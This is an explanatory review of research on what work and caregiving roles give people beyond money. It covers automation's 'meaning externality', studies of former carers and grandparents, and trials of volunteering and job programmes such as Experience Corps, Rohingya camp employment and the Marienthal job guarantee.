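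Suppose a worker will take a job only if it is worth 100 to her in total, because she could get that elsewhere. Knowing that the work is useful is worth 10 to her, and knowing that it depends on her is worth 20, so the employer has to pay her 70.

A company announces a machine that does the work just as well, and her firm doesn't buy it. Her work is as useful as before, so its usefulness is still worth 10 to her. But the machine could do the work if she stayed at home, so knowing that it depends on her is now worth only 5.

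What happens next depends on the wage. If wages adjust fully, the employer must pay 85 instead of 70 to fill the same job. The worker is no worse off, because the higher pay makes up for the lost meaning, and the firm bears the cost. But if using the machine costs 80 per job, it was too expensive before the announcement and is now cheaper than a person, so the worker loses her job to it.

If an existing contract sets her wage, she bears more of the loss. Say that she earns 80, which is 10 more than the least she would have accepted. Economists call this surplus a rent. If the machine takes away 15 of the job's value to her, she loses her whole rent of 10 and will leave unless the employer raises her pay by the other 5.

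The developer can charge up to 85 for the machine instead of 70, because the invention raised the cost of using a person. If the machine costs the developer 78 per job to run, it would lose money at a fee of 70 but make 7 at a fee of 85, so the invention is profitable only because it made the human alternative worse. Society loses, because the same work used to cost 70 and now costs 78.

This also gives developers a reason to automate meaningful jobs. Such jobs can pay less because people want to do them, which should protect them from automation, but an invention that removes the meaning also removes that protection. Gans calls the harm to workers' sense of contribution a "meaning externality" because the developer doesn't bear it. Publicity alone can cause this harm. A developer that demonstrates a machine in public before licensing it lowers the value of human work and so creates demand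 for the machine. Unlike improvements to the machine, publicity weakens the human alternative without improving the output.

This depends on how much workers value making a difference, and on how far the mere existence of a machine that can do their job reduces that value. One reason to doubt that it reduces it much is that other people could already replace most employees. A hospital can usually hire another nurse, so the difference a nurse makes is only how much better she is than the next applicant, yet many nurses find their work deeply meaningful. Perhaps people don't do this calculation. Or perhaps being replaceable by a machine is different, because a hospital needs weeks to recruit another nurse and may not find one, while every hospital can have the machine at once.

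In the closest experiment, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026, *When AI Does the Work*) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some people read that a human professional had written them and others that an AI system had. Those in the AI group found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to write a slogan of their own when invited. About 26% of all participants wrote one, so this was a relative drop of about 13%. The drop came mainly from the Dutch sample.

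Lower effort fits Gans's model, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. People rated the same slogans as worse when they thought an AI had written them, and trusted the AI less to write a good one. If they thought the machine was a poor writer, their own slogans should have seemed more necessary, and they should have written more. Dislike of an AI campaign may explain their reluctance better than a sense of being replaceable. Nikolova and colleagues also mention an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which labelling work as AI-made increased effort on a later reading task. To test the model directly, researchers would have to ask people with secure jobs whether their work still feels worthwhile once a machine can do it, and whether they would want more pay to keep doing it.

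### What income would make people leave

In Gans's model, extra pay makes up for lost meaning when wages adjust fully. In a related study, *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how large a guaranteed income they would want before leaving their jobs. Google DeepMind supported the survey. Of the respondents, 81% said they were satisfied with their jobs.

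Jacobs sorted workers by their main reason for valuing their job. One third were intrinsically motivated, by a sense of purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing to society. Another 26% valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for company and a sense of belonging, and 17% for recognition and prestige. Belonging and prestige resemble the social contact and status on Jahoda's list of latent benefits. The intrinsic group would include both the surveyor with his plans and a paramedic whose patients depend on her, so we can't tell from the survey how many people work because others need them.

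Jacobs found that most people would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their full salary. One in five would stay even if offered 120% of their salary, and among intrinsically motivated workers the share was nearly a quarter. The typical intrinsically motivated worker wanted 80% of salary to leave, compared with 70% for the typical worker motivated by pay. After adjustment for income, occupation and country, the average gap between these groups was only about 2 percentage points, or 5 to 6 after accounting for people who refused every offer.

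These answers put a limit on how much most people value the other benefits of work. Someone who valued those benefits more than she minded the effort, the commute and the lost time would want more than her full salary to give up her job. Most people would accept less, so a majority can be strongly motivated by things other than money, as Jacobs finds, and still be better off by their own account without the job on the same income. About a fifth of workers would not give up their jobs for any income offered.

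The fifth who would stay made up similar shares of low earners (21%), middle earners (18%) and high earners (22%). People's reasons for valuing a job also varied little by income or between manual and office workers. This conflicts with Yemiscigil and colleagues' suggestion that poorer Americans gained purpose by retiring possibly because work gives them less of it. How satisfied people are with a particular job may matter more than their social class. Age may also help explain the conflict, because Jacobs surveyed people of all working ages, and a builder who likes his trade at 40 may be glad to leave it at 62.

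Most lottery winners kept working, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Jacobs, because winners could keep both the prize and their salary, whereas people in the survey had to give up their job to get the income. A woman might leave her job for 80% of her salary, yet choose to keep working three days a week after winning a fortune. Hypothetical answers may also be a poor guide to what people would do. Someone who imagines leaving her job probably thinks of the first free days, and may not have considered how she would spend her time months later.

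## Losing a caregiving role

Losing a job usually means losing money as well as a role, which makes it hard to tell which loss causes the harm. People who look after a relative are mostly unpaid, so when the care ends they lose a role but not a wage. Caregiving is also a role in which one person plainly needs another. But care often ends because the relative has died, so researchers have to separate the effects of losing the role from those of grief.

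### Kinds of care and two predictions

Caregiving roles differ in how much time they take and how freely people took them on. A grandfather who minds two children on alternate Fridays has a light role that he could probably have refused. A daughter who washes, dresses and feeds her father every day has a heavy one, perhaps because nobody else would do it. Most parents chose to raise their children, but they can't give up the role, and it stays heavy for years before shrinking on a roughly predictable timetable. Grandparents' roles can be light or heavy. *Changes in Grandparental Childcare During the Pandemic and Mental Health* (Di Gessa, Bordone and Arpino, 2022) distinguishes primary carers, who take legal responsibility for raising a grandchild, from secondary carers, who help the parents.

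Researchers use different thresholds to separate light from heavy care. British studies often use 20 hours a week. A Chinese study of grandparents, *Continuity and changes in grandchild care and the risk of depression*, uses 40, the equivalent of a full-time job. The surveys that follow carers over time cover care for grandchildren and for ill, disabled or frail relatives, so they provide no information about parents whose children leave home.

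Role tension theory predicts relief when care ends, and role accumulation theory predicts that people will miss the role. Both can be true of one person, who may sleep better once the care is over and still miss being needed. Mora-Lopez, Berenguer-Poblet and colleagues (2022), in *New Life Transition of Former Caregivers*, interviewed 14 people who had cared for a relative for more than two years and had stopped more than two years earlier. They described an "emptiness of post-caring", and adjusting to it could take over three years.

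Carers may also do badly after caregiving ends because of the care itself. Oshio and Ping (2025), in *Can Cessation of Caregiving for Parents Relieve Family Caregivers’ Psychological Distress?*, describe a hypothesis that years of strain use up carers' physical and psychological resources, leaving them with serious problems. In a survey, this exhaustion would look the same as missing the role.

### Grandparents in the pandemic

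In March 2020 the English government told grandparents not to look after their grandchildren. That summer it let them start again if the grandparent lived alone or the children lived with a lone parent. Di Gessa and colleagues used a national survey to compare the mental health of 2,468 grandparents in 2018–19 with their mental health in November and December 2020. About half had been looking after grandchildren just before the first lockdown. Of these, 256 stopped completely, 568 mostly cut back or interrupted care, and 456 mostly did as much as before or more.

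Among those who stopped completely, 34.3% had at least four of eight depressive symptoms at the end of 2020, compared with 25.9% of those who carried on, an odds ratio of about 1.5. After adjustment for money, health, household, earlier symptoms and other factors, the odds ratio was 2.04 (interval 1.30 to 3.19). Applied to the 25.9% share, that gives about 42%, or 1.6 times the risk. Adjustment usually shrinks such gaps, but it widened this one, which implies that the people who stopped had looked less prone to depression beforehand. That is possible, but it makes the size of the effect depend on the statistical model. The other measures suggest a modest loss. Those who stopped scored 0.44 points lower on a ten-point life satisfaction scale and 1.39 points lower on a 36-point quality of life scale, each about a fifth of a standard deviation.

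Lockdown affected everyone in the study, and it seems to have mattered more than stopping childcare. The share of all grandparents with at least four symptoms rose from 13.8% before the pandemic to 28.9%, and even among those who carried on with childcare it was far above the earlier level. Lockdown could also explain part of the gap between the groups, because a grandparent who stopped seeing the children may have stopped seeing everyone else. Di Gessa and colleagues adjusted for medical vulnerability to the virus and for having friends or relatives who were in hospital with it or had died of it, but they had no measure of how frightened people were.

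Lost contact is harder to rule out as an explanation. The results held after adjustment for loneliness and for how often people phoned or video-called family and friends. But calls are a poor substitute for spending time with a young grandchild in person, and the survey did not ask about calls with grandchildren in particular. Only about 5% of the grandparents rarely spoke to family by phone or video, so there was also little variation to adjust for.

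Grandparents who had not been providing childcare before the pandemic also did worse than those who carried on, with 1.45 times the odds of having at least four symptoms. Their gaps in depression, quality of life and life satisfaction were 50% to 60% as large as those of grandparents who stopped. This shared part of the gap may come from missing the benefits of caring for grandchildren, or it may only show that healthier and less anxious grandparents carried on. The rest of the gap for those who stopped could come from suddenly losing a role, although the intervals overlap so much that it could also be chance.

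A sudden, open-ended interruption may be particularly hard. Di Gessa and colleagues refer to "ambiguous loss", the distress of being apart from someone who is still alive without knowing when the separation will end. They cite earlier research on grandparents who lost contact with grandchildren, in which depression rose most after sudden events such as a family crisis or an adult child's death. If uncertainty causes much of the harm, the English result is a poor guide to the effect of a change expected years ahead, such as a grandchild starting school.

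The survey also asked why people had stopped or cut back on childcare in the first lockdown. For 55%, providing it was not practical, and 43% said that the family did not need it, perhaps because the parents were at home. The second group's loss is the most relevant here, because their families no longer relied on them. Di Gessa and colleagues did not compare the mental health of the two groups, so we can't tell whether being unable to help was easier to bear than not being needed.

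### When care for a parent ends

The result is nearly the opposite for care of a frail parent. Oshio and Ping used 17 rounds of a yearly Japanese survey to follow 8,280 people. All were in their fifties in 2005, later began caring for a parent or parent-in-law, and had stopped by 2021. People counted as distressed if they scored at least 5 out of 24 on a questionnaire about feelings such as nervousness, hopelessness and worthlessness.

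In the last year before care ended, 40.8% of female caregivers were distressed. The share fell by 5.6 percentage points when care ended (interval 4.1 to 7.0) and stayed near that level for the next three years. Among men it fell from 31.7% by 1.9 points (0.3 to 3.5), and was 3.0 points lower after three years. Women had cared for longer, spent more hours a day on it and were less likely to have a paid job, so the end of care brought them more relief.

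The study probably overstates the relief somewhat. It measures the fall in distress from the year before care ended, when a parent's needs and the carer's worry may have been at their worst. It also has no comparison group of people who went on caring. But Oshio and Ping also found that distress rose while people were caring, then returned almost to its earlier level among women and fell below it among men. So the average carer does not seem to have ended up worse off than before caring began.

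The exception was the 13% or so of carers who had taken no part in hobbies, sport, community work or similar activities while they were caring. They were 8.3 percentage points more likely to be distressed than other carers, a bigger difference than the fall in distress among women when care ended. Among women, this gap remained after care ended, as did the extra distress of those who had cared for three years or more, but the extra distress of those who had lived with the parent soon disappeared. Living apart from a parent who needs help at night brings relief at once, while friendships that lapsed over years of caring take longer to rebuild. Part of the gap between carers with and without activities may exist because distressed people are more likely to give up their activities.

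### The comparison group matters

Stopping care can look good or bad, depending on whether researchers compare former carers with people who never cared or with people who are still caring. In *The Impact of Transitions in Caregiving Status on Depressive Symptoms*, Hurh, Youn and colleagues (2020) compared current and former carers with non-carers, using a Korean survey of 7,817 people aged 45 and over from 2006 to 2018. On a ten-point depression scale, women who continued to care for a relative scored 1.09 points higher than non-carers, over a third of a standard deviation, and men scored 0.62 higher. Women who had recently started caring scored 0.76 higher. People who had stopped did not differ clearly from non-carers, with women scoring 0.24 points higher and men 0.09 lower. Former carers therefore appeared less depressed than current ones, as in Japan.

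In China, grandparents who stopped minding grandchildren had slightly lower depression scores than grandparents who had done no childcare in 2015 or 2018. This seems to contradict the English finding, but the English comparison was with grandparents who carried on. The published Chinese figures allow the same comparison. Among grandmothers in the countryside, for example, those who stopped scored 0.026 below the non-carers on a logarithmic scale, while those who continued to provide at least 40 hours a week scored 0.077 above them. The difference is

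−0.026 − 0.077 = −0.103

which means that the women who stopped had depression scores about 10% lower than the women who carried on with heavy care. The same subtraction for each group gives the following results for people who stopped:

| Grandparents who stopped | Against those still providing 40 hours a week or more | Against those still providing less |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% lower | no difference |
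| Rural grandmothers | 10% lower | 2% higher |
| Rural grandfathers | 6% lower | 7% lower |
| Urban grandmothers | 7% higher | 9% higher |
| Urban grandfathers | 3% higher | 4% lower |

The differences are small and the margins of error wide, particularly in the cities, so the table can only suggest a pattern, though a plausible one. Many parents in rural China have moved away for work and left their children with grandparents, who have smaller pensions than city people and may be caring for their own parents too. For these grandparents, stopping full-time childcare is a relief. Urban grandmothers have better pensions and fewer grandchildren, and some compete for the chance to look after them. They were the only group in which those who stopped did worse than both sets of people who carried on. The same happened among the English grandparents.

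European results on stopping care are mixed, even within one study. In *An Integrated Analysis of Informal Caregiving and Psychosocial Work Stressors*, Enatsu-Møll, Aartsen and colleagues (2026) followed 13,233 people from 17 countries who were aged 50 or over and in paid work at the start. Depressive symptoms generally increased over the years, but more slowly among women who stopped giving almost daily help to someone outside their household than among women who had never been carers, which suggests relief. Among people who stopped caring for someone at home, symptoms increased as fast as among non-carers. Carers at home had started with more symptoms (0.41 points more for women and 0.24 for men, on a 12-point scale), so stopping does not seem to have closed that gap.

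The two kinds of care probably end differently. People who care for someone in their own home are often looking after a husband or wife, and when that care ends they may be newly widowed or visiting a nursing home. People who help a relative living elsewhere regain free time. The groups who had stopped caring at home were also small, at 212 women and 182 men. Enatsu-Møll and colleagues compared people's caring at the first and last interviews, so they could not look at mood just before and just after the care ended.

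### Illness, death and the role itself

A carer's mood depends on the relative's condition as well as on the work of caring. *Mental Health Trajectories of Men and Women Who Start Providing Personal Care* (Wahrendorf, McMunn and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,048 Europeans aged 50 and over who began giving regular personal care to someone in their household. It matched each with two similar people in the same country who did not become carers. Symptoms on the 12-point scale rose by 0.58 more for women who became carers than for their matches, and by 0.37 more for men. The difference for women is more than twice the improvement that pension-age comparisons find after retirement. But symptoms had begun to rise faster among future carers before they reported giving any regular care. Some may already have been helping without thinking of themselves as carers, and others may have been watching a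 husband or wife fall ill.

The Korean survey makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of worrying about a disabled relative from the effect of caring for one, because it identifies people whose disabled relative is looked after by someone else. Women in this position at two successive interviews scored 0.49 points higher for depression than women with no such relative. Women who did the caring themselves scored about 1.09 points higher than non-carers. So roughly 45% of the carers' excess may come from having a disabled relative, and the rest from providing the care. This is only an estimate, since relatives may be more seriously ill in families where one person does all the caring, and the two figures come from slightly different comparisons.

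If worry accounts for that much, then handing care over to someone else should bring less relief than care ending because the relative gets better. Hurh and colleagues found that people who had handed over care were no more depressed than people with no disabled relative, and concluded that delegating care can restore carers' mental health. For women, though, the difference was 0.13 points (p = 0.74), which implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 0.9. The study therefore can't show whether these women had recovered fully or still had most of the extra depression found in women who were still caring.

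Death is the most common way for care of very old people to end. In *Transition to bereavement*, a study of people looking after relatives in advanced old age, 28.8% stopped within a year. Death accounted for 19.6 points of this, a move into an institution for 6.0 and a handover to another family member or friend for 2.7. In Japan, 55% of exits coincided with the parent's death. Grief and relief then arrive in the same week and can hide each other. Suppose that the end of the work reduces distress by 10 points for everybody, while grief adds 8 points among the 55% whose parent has died. The average fall is

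10 − (0.55 × 8) = 5.6 points

exactly what Oshio and Ping found among women. A fall of 5.6 points for everybody and no lasting grief would produce the same average.

Oshio and Ping's adjustment for bereavement favours the second reading, because people whose parent had died were no more distressed than those whose caregiving had ended in another way. But their model uses a single figure for the whole period from the year before care ended to three years after, so extra distress after the death could cancel out lower distress before it. Losing a very old parent is also different from losing a spouse. *Experiences of oldest-old caregivers whose partner is approaching end-of-life*, a review of research on very old couples, reports that caring for a dying spouse continued to harm carers' health for years after the death. It is hard to tell from such studies whether the cause is grief, exhaustion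 or the loss of the role, since all three begin or end with the death.

The pandemic offers some evidence on carers whose role continued. Ervin, Fleitas Alfonzo and colleagues (2024), in *Unpaid caregiving and mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that the pandemic harmed carers' mental health more than other people's. But in one of the British studies, the extra distress was mainly among new carers, while people who had been caring before the pandemic differed little in distress from those who had never been carers. In *Family care during the first COVID-19 lockdown in Germany*, life satisfaction rose most among people who had already been providing a great deal of care and continued to do so. Carers seem to adapt to the role over time, which may make it easier to bear but also harder to give up.

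### Carers' deaths

Carers report worse mental health than other people but live longer. Janson, Willeke and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality, Morbidity and Health-Related Outcomes in Informal Caregivers Compared to Non-Caregivers*, reviewed five studies that followed carers and non-carers for 3 to 13 years. In all five, carers had lower death rates, from 0.62 to 0.92 times those of non-carers. But in German health-insurance records that the review covers, carers' odds of being newly diagnosed with depression over five years were 1.38 times those of non-carers.

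More recent research does not support the idea that caring for someone generally raises the risk of death. *Being a Caregiver Does Not Increase Mortality Risk at 10-Year Follow-Up* (Cheung, Manvelian and colleagues, 2023) bases the conclusion in its title on a national sample of 2,367 Americans aged 57 to 85. An older, much-quoted study found that husbands and wives who felt strained by caring had a 63% higher risk of death than people who were not carers, while those who felt no strain had no extra risk. But people whose own health is failing are likely to find caring a strain, so the feeling may have been a sign of illness.

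The largest difference in mortality between carers and other people probably comes from a version of the healthy-worker effect. *Age-dependency in mortality of family caregivers* (Mikkola, Kautiainen and colleagues, 2020) compared all 42,256 people who received Finland's allowance for family carers in 2012 with people of the same age, sex and municipality. Over six years, 8.1% of the carers and 11.6% of the others died. After adjustment for income and education, the death rate was 36% lower among female carers and 27% lower among male carers. There was little or no difference among young adults, and the gap widened quickly after about 60, when poor health begins to stop many people from looking after anyone.

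The causes of death also suggest that healthier people are more likely to become carers. Carers were only 14% less likely than non-carers to die of cancer but 71% less likely to die of dementia. Caring for a relative probably doesn't prevent most dementia deaths, whereas early dementia would plausibly keep someone from becoming a family's main carer.

Caring may still have some physical benefits. *Health behaviour changes around transitions into and out of unpaid caregiving* (Pfeifer, Lacey and colleagues, 2026) followed British adults from 2013 to 2023 and compared each person with their own earlier habits. When people became carers, their odds of being physically inactive fell by 16%. When they stopped, the odds rose by 9%, and by 21% among people aged 65 and over. Such surveys count tasks like lifting someone out of a bath as exercise, though these may strain the back more than walking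 does. People who retire from manual jobs also lose their main source of exercise, which may have contributed to extra deaths among Austrian and American men.

The odds of being a smoker rose by 16% when people became carers but did not clearly fall when care ended (odds ratio 0.96, interval 0.86 to 1.07). Diet and drinking did not clearly change when care ended either. A former carer may therefore keep smoking while exercising less, which is a poor combination for someone of 70, but the changes are small and Pfeifer and colleagues did not study deaths.

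No study in this group measured mortality starting from the end of caregiving. The Finnish data give indirect evidence, because they classify people by whether they were carers in 2012 and count their deaths up to 2017, including deaths among those who had stopped providing care. A large rise in deaths after care ended would have narrowed the carers' survival advantage. That advantage was still large, so such a rise is unlikely, although carers' good initial health could hide a moderate one.

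### Why some feel relief and others loss

The intensity of care is the best-supported explanation for why stopping helps some carers and harms others. Carers in Japan and Korea, who were helping parents or relatives who could not manage alone, were less distressed once they had stopped. In China, stopping helped rural grandmothers most when they would otherwise have been providing full-time childcare. Urban grandmothers there and grandparents in England seem to have been worse off after stopping. Di Gessa and colleagues did not measure the English grandparents' hours, but secondary childcare like theirs is usually much lighter than the daily care of a frail parent. Very heavy care can cause harm that lasts after it ends, so carers do not always recover fully when they stop.

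The Japanese carers with no social activities stayed more distressed after care ended than those who had some, regardless of how much relief they felt. Similarly, retirees with nothing to replace their job do worst. In both cases, the activities had usually begun before the loss, and finding them afterwards may be much harder.

Continued contact probably matters, but the evidence is less direct. English grandparents lost the role and most of their time with the children at once, so we can't separate the two effects. In Japan, former carers whose parent had died were not the worst off, as they should have been if only contact mattered, since death ends it. A better test would follow grandparents who see the children as often as before but no longer look after them, because the family has found a nursery place or, in future, a machine that does the same job.

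Being able to choose when to stop explains less than one might expect. The Japanese carers did not choose their parents' deaths, and many of the English grandparents did not choose to stop during lockdown, yet the carers improved and the grandparents got worse. The two groups may have differed in whether they wanted to go on doing the work. A daughter can want her father to live but not want to keep lifting him out of bed, while a grandmother may want to spend Friday afternoons with her grandchildren. None of these surveys included a question about whether carers would have carried on if they could.

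## Which new roles protect people

Retirees and former carers do worst when they have nothing to replace the role they lost, but this may be partly because people who stay busy are often healthier and better off to begin with. To test whether a new role helps, a few researchers have given people one and measured what happened.

A substitute role is a position that someone takes up after losing another and that supplies some of what the lost one gave. It differs from a pastime because somebody relies on the person who holds it. For example, a retired bus driver who walks his dog every morning has a pastime. If he also walks the dog of a neighbour who can't manage the stairs, his morning is almost the same, but he now has a role because the neighbour depends on him.

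Some activities fall between pastimes and roles that other people depend on. A choir with fourteen sopranos can easily manage if one misses a rehearsal, but it needs its treasurer to pay for the hall. A pastime can provide a timetable, exercise and company, but status and a shared purpose are harder to get from it because they usually depend on other people wanting what the person does.

### Volunteering

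Volunteering, meaning unpaid work for people outside the family, is the most studied substitute role. *Is volunteering a public health intervention?* (Jenkinson, Dickens and colleagues, 2013) pooled five cohort studies, which follow large groups of people for years without intervening. Over four to seven years, volunteers had a 22% lower risk of death than non-volunteers (interval 10% to 34%), after adjustment for health, money and habits. *Health benefits and harms of older adult volunteering* (Williams, Maghidman and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 17 papers on mortality linked volunteering to lower death rates. Cohort studies also tend to find fewer depressive symptoms and more life satisfaction among volunteers. Chan and colleagues report that benefits appear from about one hour a week, with only small gains beyond two.

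Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to volunteer or not, find much less benefit. Jenkinson and colleagues found five, and the three that measured depression showed no difference between the groups. Volunteering also did not clearly improve self-esteem, self-rated health or purpose in life. Williams and colleagues found only five trials that met their criteria and rated all of them at high risk of bias. Just one of the five trial reports on depression in their review found a statistically clear improvement.

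Part of the gap comes from who volunteers. Poorer people and people with long-term illnesses are much less likely to do it. Suppose that volunteering has no effect on survival, and that 300 of 1,000 people aged 70 are ill. Over the next few years, 30% of the ill and 10% of the healthy will die. Only 10% of the ill volunteer, compared with 30% of the healthy. The death rates are then:

- volunteers: (9 + 21) ÷ 240 = 12.5%
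- everyone else: (81 + 49) ÷ 760 = 17.1%

In this example, volunteers have 0.73 times the risk of death of non-volunteers, even though volunteering did not help them. Adjusting for health would remove the gap if researchers knew who was ill, but surveys miss much illness. If a survey recorded only half of it, the adjusted risk ratio would still be about 0.82, well within the interval from the real cohort studies.

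The trials were too small to settle the matter either. The five that Jenkinson and colleagues found had 308 participants between them at the final analysis, or about 31 in each arm of an average trial. A trial of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is several times the average effect of retirement on depressive symptoms, so it would usually miss a moderate benefit. The evidence is therefore compatible with either a modest effect or none.

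There is little research on volunteers who have recently lost a role. In one study that Williams and colleagues include, volunteering was associated with fewer depressive symptoms only among people who had not recently lost a spouse. Grief may be too strong for a benefit of this size to show, or newly widowed people may need more than a few hours of volunteering. People forced out of work by illness are also among the least likely to volunteer, so ordinary volunteering probably reaches those with the greatest need least often.

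### Roles designed for volunteers

Two larger trials tested roles that researchers had designed with the volunteers' own wellbeing in mind. One tested Experience Corps, an American programme that trains people aged 50 and over to help young children in primary schools. Its designers thought older people would stay for years if the work was meaningful and visibly helped the children (*What is the effect of intergenerational activities on the wellbeing*). They also built in exercise and mental effort, hoping to reach people who would never join a health class.

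Carlson and Rebok (2019), in *The Impact of Meaningful Volunteer Engagement in Aging Adults*, describe the Baltimore trial, which had 702 participants, 91% of them African American. Volunteers helped with reading, maths and the school library for 15 hours a week over two school years, and walked to and around the school three or four days a week. Gruenewald, Tanner and colleagues (2016), in *The Baltimore Experience Corps Trial*, examined whether this made volunteers feel more generative, meaning that they cared about and contributed to younger generations. The USC Leonard Davis School of Gerontology, where Gruenewald worked, reported that it did. Feeling generative is closer to feeling needed than anything a depression questionnaire measures.

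Other results look good but are less certain. *Study protocol of the ‘HEAL-HOA’ dual randomized controlled trial* lists improvements in depressive symptoms, social networks, walking speed and memory among volunteers in two Experience Corps trials, compared with people on a waiting list. *Program Practices Predict Intergenerational Interaction Among Children and Adults* reports that volunteers who took part more gained more. However, people were randomly assigned to the programme, not to how often they attended, and healthier, keener people probably came more often. Some volunteers also felt that their talents were underused, as a retired engineer might if the school had him sharpen pencils all morning instead of relying on his skills.

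Experience Corps reached people who seldom volunteer. The review *Formal Volunteering Among Economically Marginalized Older Americans* describes how programmes like this one recruited people on low incomes, partly by offering them money. Low-income participants in Experience Corps were more physically active after four to eight months, and still were after three years. A separate study in the review found larger self-reported gains among volunteers in the poorest fifth by wealth.

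The other trial took place in Hong Kong during the pandemic. *The effects of volunteering on loneliness among lonely older adults* (2025) reports on 375 people aged 50 to 70 who had no job, felt lonely and had volunteered fewer than four times in the past year. Researchers assigned 185 of them to support other lonely people by telephone for at least two hours a week over six months. The people they called were older, poor, living alone and without internet access. According to *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the volunteers first practised in small groups for six weeks. Some learned to teach mindfulness exercises, some to help people plan rewarding activities, and others simply to befriend them.

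After six months, the callers had become less lonely than the comparison group by 0.41 standard deviations on one scale and 0.70 on another. They also had better social networks, more support and higher life satisfaction (Jiang, Yeung and colleagues, 2025, *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults Through*).

This trial is especially useful because the 190 people in its comparison group were given activities too. They attended social gatherings and classes on psychological health, which gave them company and somewhere to go, but nobody relied on them. Their loneliness did not clearly fall on the first scale, so a role did more than something close to a pastime. However, the callers also had more one-to-one conversation, and people who know they are supposed to be helping may report feeling better, so the role itself may not explain the whole difference.

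Most of the benefits had disappeared after twelve months. People who were still volunteering for more than two hours a week were less lonely than those who had stopped, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benefits depend on continuing to volunteer. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to continue or stop, and lonely or discouraged people may have been more likely to stop. The trial also excluded anyone with severe health problems or less than three years of secondary school, so it provides little evidence about people who had to stop working because they were ill.

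### Paid work

A bridge job is paid work between a career and full retirement, often with shorter hours. It can supply income and all five of Jahoda's latent benefits, so it should be the closest substitute for the old job. Partly retired people in Hawaii reported about as much purpose as people still working, and Chan and colleagues conclude that some kinds of bridge job help offset a loss of purpose. Jenkinson and colleagues cite an English survey in which retirees who did paid work or volunteered had higher wellbeing than retirees who were caring for someone.

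This evidence is weak because both surveys compared different people on a single date, and Xu and colleagues cite research in which younger and healthier retirees were more likely to take bridge jobs. A manager who left on good terms can return as a consultant two days a week, but a roofer whose knees gave out at 58 usually can't, and he is more likely to have left unwillingly.

Experiments give better evidence that a job supplies something besides money. The clearest evidence comes from camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, who fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and can't legally work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups. One group worked about three days a week for eight weeks. They walked through their part of the camp four times a day and counted how many neighbours were doing different activities,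 which took a total of two and a half hours a day. A cash group received the same amount of money for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received a small fee for the survey.

Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar things into one standardised index. The job raised it by 0.21 compared with the control group, and the cash raised it by 0.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The part of the gain that did not come from money was therefore

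0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15

or about 70% of the total. Depression was very common in the camps, affecting 78% of the sample at the start, and the job lowered the rate by ten percentage points compared with the control group. It reduced depressive symptoms by 0.24 standard deviations. Refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence had started the study 0.26 above the others, so the two effects are about the same size.

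The workers seem to have noticed the benefit. When the eight weeks ended, the researchers offered them one more week at various wages, and around two-thirds were willing to work it unpaid. More than half chose unpaid work even when they could have earned about $2.50, roughly their average savings, by answering a short survey instead. Hope of getting another job doesn't seem to explain this. Giving some participants a certificate to show employers made no difference to their wellbeing, and six weeks later the former workers were no more likely than the cash group to expect work.

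Hussam and colleagues could trace the job's effect on standing in the family better than its other benefits. They asked people to rank themselves against the person who brought most value to their family, who counted as a 10. Men ranked themselves higher if they had the job and lower if they received only the cash, whereas women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Men in this community are expected to earn the family's living, so receiving money without working for it may make a man more aware that he can't. The researchers found little sign that the job's value to the community mattered, even though its purpose was to collect information about the camp.

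Cash can be enough in other places. Quattrochi, Bisimwa and colleagues (2022), in *Cash-like vouchers improve psychological well-being of vulnerable and displaced persons*, ran an experiment with 976 households in eastern Congo, where fighting had repeatedly driven people from their homes. Vouchers improved their wellbeing without any work. The Rohingya in Bangladesh had been in their camps for longer and received regular aid, and money probably does more for people's state of mind when they lack essentials. Even there, cash alone raised life satisfaction substantially, though it did little for the index as a whole.

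A job guarantee provides work for everyone who has been unemployed for long enough. Austria tested one from 2020 to 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that contains Marienthal, where Jahoda studied unemployment in the 1930s. Every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more could have about eight weeks of training, followed by a job at the minimum wage for their occupation. To evaluate the program, Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the first 62 people by age, education, health and work history, then randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier.

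The table compares the early starters with people still waiting for a job in February 2021, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the programme had no effect.

| Outcome | Still waiting | Started early | Gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 3% |
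| Regular activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 16% |
| Timetable | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Freedom from depressive symptoms | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 31% |

All the latent benefits moved in the right direction, and a general measure of wellbeing improved clearly. The effect on depression is uncertain because only 42 people answered those questions. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about a tenth of the scale worse to nearly a fifth better. The people still waiting knew that a job was coming and already seemed happier than similar unemployed people in nearby towns, so the experiment may understate the programme's effect. Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with the people in those towns and found that most of the benefits lasted into the following years.

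Unlike the refugee experiment, this one can't separate the effects of work from those of money, because the early starters' average income rose from €888 to €1,280 a month. But it is the better guide to what happens when people in a rich country lose a job and can't find another. No one turned down a job the programme offered after the training, although they could have refused without losing their benefits. Of the 112 people who became eligible over three and a half years, 80 found work, most of them in a new social enterprise. Its staff fitted hours and tasks to each person's health and family duties, and some of the projects, such as restoring furniture and helping elderly residents, were the participants' own ideas.

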